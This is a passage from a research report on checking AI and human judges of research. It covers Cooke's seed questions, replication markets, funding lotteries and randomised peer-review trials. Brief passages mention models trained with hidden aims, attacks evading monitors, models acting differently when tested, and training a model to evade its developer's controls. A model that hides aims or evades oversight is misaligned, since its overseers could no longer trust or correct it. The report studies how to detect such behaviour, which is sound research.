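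Mao tested the AI judge by giving it papers retrieved for a different question. It should have found that none of them addressed the question, but 20% of the time it still reported that they did, compared with 74% for the right papers. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping their definitions, also changed many of its verdicts. The judge seems to have relied partly on what label names such as "answered" suggest.

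Mao concludes that the labels are at fault, and plans to use fewer, with conditions that a reader can check. Annotators should also have to agree with one another before anyone uses their labels to test a judge. The astronomers' papers report measurements of particular planets, so it should be easier to tell whether someone has answered a question about them than one about hidden aims in AI.

In August 2026, Mao began a cleaner test by fixing a set of 200 new questions from four methods to compare with papers published from 2027 to 2030. No current model can have read those papers, but the results will not be available before 2031.

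### What would support transfer

A correlation between two tests across many models would not be enough to show that skill carries over, because newer models do better on almost everything. If two tests each correlate at 0.9 with general capability, they will correlate with each other at about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 even if nothing else connects them. A more useful comparison is among models of similar general capability, to see whether those that predict results better also do better on the stand-ins for open questions.

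Testing whether skill on checkable questions carries over to open ones takes more data than anyone has collected. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between scores on the two kinds of questions requires about 29 models, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. The scores also have to be precise. If models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, a test needs about 400 independent pairs to reach a reliability of 0.8, more than four times as many as TASTE has.

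Training experiments need fewer models. Researchers could train copies of one model, each on a different proxy, such as predicting results or finding planted errors, and train another copy on something unrelated. They would then test all the copies on finished research and specialist tasks from other fields. Since the copies start out equal, a consistent advantage for one of them would have to come from its training. Tong and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they trained a model on citations and found that it was better at predicting review scores, but citations and review scores both reflect what researchers like.

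Researchers should also vary how much the test differs from the training. They could start with later papers in the same field, then move to other fields, then hide the score, and finally use projects whose results took years to interpret. If a trained model kept most of its advantage at every step, it would be reasonable to expect some skill on open questions. If the advantage disappeared at the first change of field, as it did for the small model trained on leaderboards, there would be little reason to rely on it in tests that differ more from the training.

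The most informative finished projects are those whose results surprised the field, because an AI that merely repeats expert opinion will get them wrong. The test would also have to include projects that turned out as expected, or an AI could succeed by always contradicting the experts. Success on both kinds would show that an AI can tell when the prevailing view is wrong, at least where evidence eventually corrected it. Extending this conclusion to questions that still lack such evidence would require a further assumption.

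## Which checks from the study of science carry over

People who assess rare disasters, award grants or study science have long relied on judges whose verdicts nobody could check in time. They test these judges on questions whose answers can be checked, or they create outcomes to compare with the verdicts. Each method depends on an assumption that may not hold for open safety questions.

### Cooke's classical model

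In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to decide how much weight each expert's estimate of a technical risk deserves. His classical model adds seed questions, whose answers the examiner knows and the experts don't, to the questions that matter. It works as follows:

1. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the answer lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one.
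2. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The examiner counts how many seed answers fell into each.
3. The examiner calculates a calibration score, which is low if the counts are far from those percentages.
4. The examiner calculates an information score, which is high if the expert gave narrow ranges.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a threshold. The examiner then averages the experts' answers to the real questions using these weights.

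The calibration score starts from

mismatch = 2 × *N* × Σ *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of answers that fell into an interval and *p* is the share that should have. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were accurate would show at least this much mismatch by chance (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). It is thus a p-value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains.

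The information score for one question is

information = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *r*)

where *r* is the share of the plausible range that an interval covers. If the answer is a percentage, an expert who gives 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, and one who gives 5, 40 and 90 scores 0.03.

Here is an invented example with ten seed questions and a calibration threshold of 0.05:

| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Average information | Product | Weight |
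|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 57% |
| Hugo | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 43% |
| Jonas | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0% |

Jonas sounds the most precise, but his ranges missed six of the ten answers when they should have missed only one, so he gets no weight, regardless of seniority.

### How well the weights work

Overconfidence like Jonas's is common. In 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*, a review of the method. The differences between experts also seem to be real. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected 6,508 answers to seed questions from 516 experts, about 13 each, and found that the differences within panels were too large to be due to chance.

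In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and test them, performance weights did better in 32 studies. That test is too easy, a problem that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out in an earlier comparison. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

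However, the weighted answers were only about three-quarters as well calibrated as the equally weighted ones. They scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative, and Colson and Cooke scored both methods by multiplying calibration by information. Cooke's model uses the same product to set weights. An engineer who needs a usable range might accept this trade, but a developer deciding whether an AI model is safe to deploy might not, since a narrow range that misses the truth is the error the developer most needs to avoid. Lin and Cheng (2009) ran an earlier test in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. When they left out one seed question at a time, performance weights no longer clearly beat equal weights, although both beat relying on the best expert alone.

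Ten or so seed questions also give little information about any one expert. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The seed questions should also be independent. If five of them concern the same experiment, an expert who misunderstands it will miss all five. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

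An AI can answer 1,546 questions in an afternoon, so the limit is the supply of questions rather than the judge's time. But the model weights each judge separately. Five copies of an AI would each get full weight, and together they could outvote a human expert who was just as accurate. An examiner would have to treat closely related AIs as one judge.

### What would make a fair seed question in AI safety

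A fair seed question requires the same kind of reasoning as the question that matters. A judge who knows how many parameters a model has may be well informed, but that doesn't help to decide whether the model has hidden aims. The answer must also be missing from the AI's training data and from anything the human experts have read. These are some possible sources:

| Seed question | How the examiner knows the answer | What it leaves untested |
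|---|---|---|
| In a finished but unpublished experiment, how many attacks slipped past the monitor? | The team has counted them | Whether the result applies to a more capable model |
| Does this model have a hidden aim? | Researchers trained the aim into it, or didn't | Aims that nobody intended, in models that hide them better |
| How far did this defence's success rate fall in the year after publication? | Later attacks, from after the AI's knowledge cut-off | Attackers more capable than today's |
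| Does this objection to an argument succeed? | Logic settles it, as with the argument about Aunt Dahlia | Arguments whose premises people dispute |

The hidden-aim question comes closest to the question a safety assessment has to answer. In 2025 a group led by Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and had four teams investigate it without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it. An examiner could mix such models with ordinary ones, ask judges for the probability that each has a hidden aim, and score their calibration on a question that resembles the open one. But a judge could do well by learning how researchers typically plant aims.

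Whoever chooses the questions can also bias the result. Researchers remember surprising experiments, so a set chosen from memory would reward judges who always expect surprises. Drawing the questions at random from a laboratory's complete list of finished experiments would avoid this.

The classical model assumes that judges who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real ones. Colson and Cooke's test only partly supports this, because it uses performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. Nobody can test whether good performance carries over to open safety questions, so doing badly on seed questions is a stronger reason to distrust a judge than doing well is to trust one.

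### Forecasting replications

Another way to get answers is to repeat published studies and see who predicted which ones would replicate. In a replication market, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a new team repeats a study with new data and finds a significant effect in the same direction. The final price is taken as the estimated probability that the study will replicate.

Anna Dreber and colleagues reported the first large test of prediction markets for replication in 2015, using 41 psychology studies. Sixteen of them (39%) replicated. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction that a study would replicate, the markets were right for 71% of the studies, and a survey of the same traders was right for 58%. Predicting that every study would fail would have been right 61% of the time, so the markets were informative, but not very. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues found better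 accuracy with 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the market was right about 18 of the 21.

Later results have been closer to the first. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication outcomes, and 0.26 between survey forecasts and outcomes, in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026). Market prices implied that 70% of the studies would replicate, and 57% did. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its outcome.

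The largest project of this kind is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE's teams drew claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and had people and machines predict which would replicate. Researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them.

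*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two ways of collecting human forecasts for 37 of the replications, a market and a structured discussion much like the IDEA protocol. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each method gave the claim that replicated a higher probability about 76% of the time. The market classified 73% of the claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two claims.

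### AI forecasts of replication

SCORE also funded three automated systems. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. Their developers had designed them to predict experts' assessments, and they reproduced the spread of human judgments modestly well. Any benchmark that uses expert labels risks a similar result, because these systems showed no detectable skill even though the experts they were built to imitate had some.

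More recent systems do better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated much of SCORE, began a competition in which teams use automated methods to estimate the probability that each claim will replicate. The competition uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. The results come from the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

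| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Before the second round, teams received the outcomes of the first, whose claims came from the same programme. The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour. The teams kept most of their ability to rank claims, but their probabilities became too high, possibly because they had learned to expect more than half of claims to replicate. A system with this bias could still help a funder decide which findings to check first. It would be less suitable for a safety assessment, which depends on the probability itself.

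These figures probably overstate the systems' performance slightly, since the table counts only each team's best set of forecasts. With only 41 claims, a forecaster who always says 30% or 70% also has a margin of error of about 0.06, so many of the teams in the third round may not differ from the baseline.

Combining human and machine forecasts might help. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), automated traders and 97 researchers traded in prediction markets on 30 replications, and the markets with both did at least as well as those with only automated traders. The markets ran in 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

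Replication outcomes are also a noisy target for forecasters. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to show whether an effect is real. The label ceiling therefore applies to replication outcomes as it does to expert ratings.

### Which safety findings could be replicated

Many empirical claims in AI safety would suit such a project, for example that a defence stops most jailbreaks, that a model behaves differently when it seems to be under test, or that a detector trained on one model's lies works on another's. An examiner could draw claims at random from published papers, ask AI models and researchers how likely each one is to replicate, and then commission the replications.

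The examiner would have to define success beforehand. SCORE separates reproducing a result (the same analysis on the same data), testing its robustness (other reasonable analyses of the same data) and replicating it (new data). It found that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. For an AI paper, the equivalents might be rerunning the original code, changing the prompts or the scoring, and using a different model. A finding about one model could pass the first two tests and fail the third even if nobody made a mistake.

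Replication is easier in AI safety than in psychology in one respect, because nobody has to recruit new participants. Agents might also do much of the work. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* introduces a test in which agents must commit to a plan, carry out the replication and interpret the result, including for claims that fail to replicate. But developers withdraw old models, which can make an exact replication impossible within a few years.

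Using replication forecasts to test research judgment assumes that an outcome will eventually be known and that it bears on the judgment being tested. The first assumption holds for much of empirical safety research, but not for conceptual questions, where there is nothing to repeat. The second is more doubtful, because a replication shows whether a finding is real, not whether it is important, and a trivial result about a toy model may replicate perfectly. The forecasts are still useful because safety assessments rest on published findings, and a judge who can't tell which findings will hold up shouldn't be combining them.

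### Why a record of approved work misleads

Seed questions and replications test judges on something other than their ordinary decisions. A funder could instead look at how its own choices turned out, but it normally sees results only for the proposals it approved.

Suppose a judge approves 20 of 100 proposals and 12 of them succeed. If 16 of the other 80 would have succeeded, the judge is good, since approved proposals succeed three times as often (60% against 20%). But the funder's record would be the same if 48 of the 80 would have succeeded, in which case the judge is no better than a lottery.

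Approval can also cause success, as it does when senior researchers favour a research direction. A judge could therefore build an excellent record by favouring work at random, as long as their approval helps the work succeed. An AI trained on such a record also gets no examples of ideas that would have worked but that earlier judges disliked.

The easiest remedy is to trace what happened to rejected work, as Cortes and Lawrence did for NeurIPS and editors have done at medical journals. Anyone using this method must assume that the papers they can't find resemble the ones they can, which is unlikely because authors abandon weak papers more often. They must also assume that rejection itself changes little, although authors often revise a paper before sending it elsewhere. The method hardly works for proposals, because unfunded research usually produces no result to trace.

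### Lotteries and random execution

Funding by lottery allows stronger checks. A funder can approve the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for the rest, much as Fang and colleagues suggested for the NIH. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has drawn lots among eligible applications for one type of grant since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots between near-equal applications since 2021. Winners and losers of the draw are alike on average, so later differences between them show the effect of the funding. Among the winners, the funder can check whether proposals with higher scores had better results, because the scores did not decide who won.

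Funders mostly use lotteries to save effort or to be fair when reviewers can't choose between applications. They draw lots among proposals with similar scores, and this range restriction makes it hard to tell whether the scores predict anything. They also exclude the proposals that reviewers liked least, where a serious reviewing mistake would be hardest to notice.

To learn about those, a funder has to carry out some proposals that it would otherwise reject, chosen at random. In the example above, it could run 20 of the 80 rejected proposals. If the judge is good, about four will succeed, and if the judge is useless, about 12 will. Each one stands for four proposals, so the funder can estimate how many successes there would have been overall:

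estimated successes = sum over successful proposals of 1 / (chance that the funder would run the proposal)

With 12 successes among the approved proposals and four in the sample, the estimate is 12 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 28 good proposals. The judge would have found 12 of them, or 43%. The estimate of 28 has a margin of error of about 12, which is large but small enough to distinguish a good judge from a useless one.

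The funder can save money by giving better-rated proposals a higher chance of being funded, perhaps 50% for those just below the cut-off and 5% for the worst-rated. But a single success among the worst-rated would then count as 20 successes, so one lucky result could change the conclusion about the judge.

### The cost when agents do the work

Carrying out randomly chosen proposals used to be too expensive for most research. Under the fellowship terms described at the start of this report, one project uses up to $120,000 of computing, so carrying out 20 rejected proposals would cost up to $2.4 million and take 160 months of researchers' time.

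AI agents have removed much of this cost for small experiments. Kanke's agents attempted every proposed experiment, so there was no selection to correct for. A developer whose agents already run hundreds of experiments could reserve 5% of its computing for proposals that its AI judge ranked low. This would provide a continuous check on the judge, and some of those proposals would succeed.

The results would depend on the agents as well as the proposals. If an agent fails to get a difficult method working, the failure makes the method look bad and seems to confirm the view of a judge who disliked it. The same agents should also run some highly rated proposals, without seeing any of the ratings. Ideally, they would not be copies of the judge, since a model that undervalues an approach may also carry it out badly or overlook what is interesting in the result. People would have to check at least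 some of the outcomes, and their time would probably become the main cost.

A few safety experiments are too dangerous to select at random, such as training a model to evade its developer's controls outside a secure setting. A funder can exclude these before the judge scores any proposals. If it excluded them afterwards, it could be tempted to label proposals as dangerous because it disliked them.

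Random execution rests on the assumption that carrying out a proposal reveals its worth. Carrying out the scaffold proposal would produce a count of successful attacks but would not show whether the question was worth four months of two people's time. The outcome of a whole research direction may take years to become clear and may again depend on what the field thinks of that direction. The method corrects the record of outcomes where outcomes can be recorded, which covers much of the empirical work and little of the conceptual work.

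### Randomised trials of AI in peer review

The designs described so far test judges. Conferences have also begun to test what happens to peer review when AI becomes part of it.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large randomised trial of AI feedback on peer reviews, run at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. An AI system checked about half of 44,831 reviews, chosen at random, and privately pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It was not meant to supply new ideas, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

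Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. That figure excludes reviews that the system classified as needing no feedback. Among all reviews in the half selected for feedback, the rate was at least 22%, still more than twice the control group's. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was revised preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews that adopted most of the suggestions. Average scores did not change detectably. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

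For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference added an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which cost less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues and made more technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

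Because every paper received an AI review, Biswas and colleagues had no control group and couldn't measure the effect on decisions. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation. People who found the reviews useful may have been more likely to respond.

The largest trial so far took place at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. A conservative policy banned language models, and a permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one.

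| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The trial is weak evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a forbidden use. In a second comparison, which randomised reviewers instead of papers, software classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, a gap of 13 percentage points. The estimated effect of the policy on scores had a margin of error of 0.07 points. If the policy affected scores only through that 13-point gap, an AI-written review could raise or lower a score by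 as much as half a point.

More evidence will come from a trial announced by NeurIPS (2026), which randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with a language model, or with a language model and structured guidance. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than unusually good reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Results are less favourable for checking the work behind a paper. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI help gave people no measurable advantage in checking whether social science results could be reproduced, and that teams with AI detected fewer major errors.

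### Better reviews and better choices

None of these studies shows whether AI leads people to choose better research. Longer, clearer reviews help authors, but a conference can receive much better reviews and still accept the same papers.

A conference's choices can change without changing its acceptance rate, because conferences accept a roughly fixed share of submissions. If AI advice led ICML to replace 500 weak papers with 500 strong ones, the acceptance rate and the average score could both stay the same. To detect the improvement, researchers would have to track how the papers fared later.

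The ICML trial is large enough to test whether review scores predict citations better under one policy than the other. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.20 with citations a few years later under one policy. With 1,686 papers in one group and 15,191 in the other, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the correlation under the other policy were about 0.27. They would need to trace the rejected papers too, and citations would still be a proxy outcome. But the random assignment has already happened, so the follow-up would cost little.

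Conference papers are also finished work, so a trial at a funder, where reviewers judge proposals, would come closer to testing research judgment. An AI and a human panel would each select proposals, and the funder would support those that both chose. Where they disagreed, it would toss a coin to decide whose choice to fund. It could then compare how the AI's and the panel's choices turned out, without spending more than usual. Because the funder would see the outcome of only one choice in each disagreement, this trial would need several times the 195 or so disagreements calculated earlier.

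For open safety questions, a randomised trial can measure whether AI advice makes reviewers more thorough, more confident or more likely to agree, but not whether their conclusions are more often right. Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't provide the correct answers needed to judge their conclusions.

The table below compares these designs with duplicate panels, like those at NeurIPS, and with planted errors. Its last three columns are the kinds of question distinguished at the start of this report.

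| Design | Questions that time will settle | Questions that an experiment can settle | Open safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | Weight judges by earlier forecasts of the same kind | Weight judges by predictions of unpublished results | Can expose overconfident judges; good scores count only if skill carries over |
| Replication forecasts | Useful if others will repeat the work anyway | Strong, because the examiner can commission the replication | Test the findings behind an answer, not the answer |
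| Tracing rejected work | Good for papers that appear elsewhere | Poor for proposals that nobody carried out | Shows only how others received the work |
| Funding lotteries | Separate the effect of funding from merit | The same, within the range of scores in the draw | Supply no verdict |
| Running random low-rated proposals | Possible but slow | Strong, and now affordable for small experiments | Supplies more evidence but no verdict |
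| Randomised trials of AI advice | Can show whether choices improve, if someone follows up the work | Can show whether the chosen experiments succeed more often | Can show effects on reviews and agreement, not on accuracy |
| Duplicate panels | Measure reliability | Measure reliability | Measure reliability, but miss errors that both panels share |
| Planted errors | Expose reviewers who miss flaws | Expose reviewers who miss flaws | Expose reviewers who miss flaws, but don't test judgments of importance |
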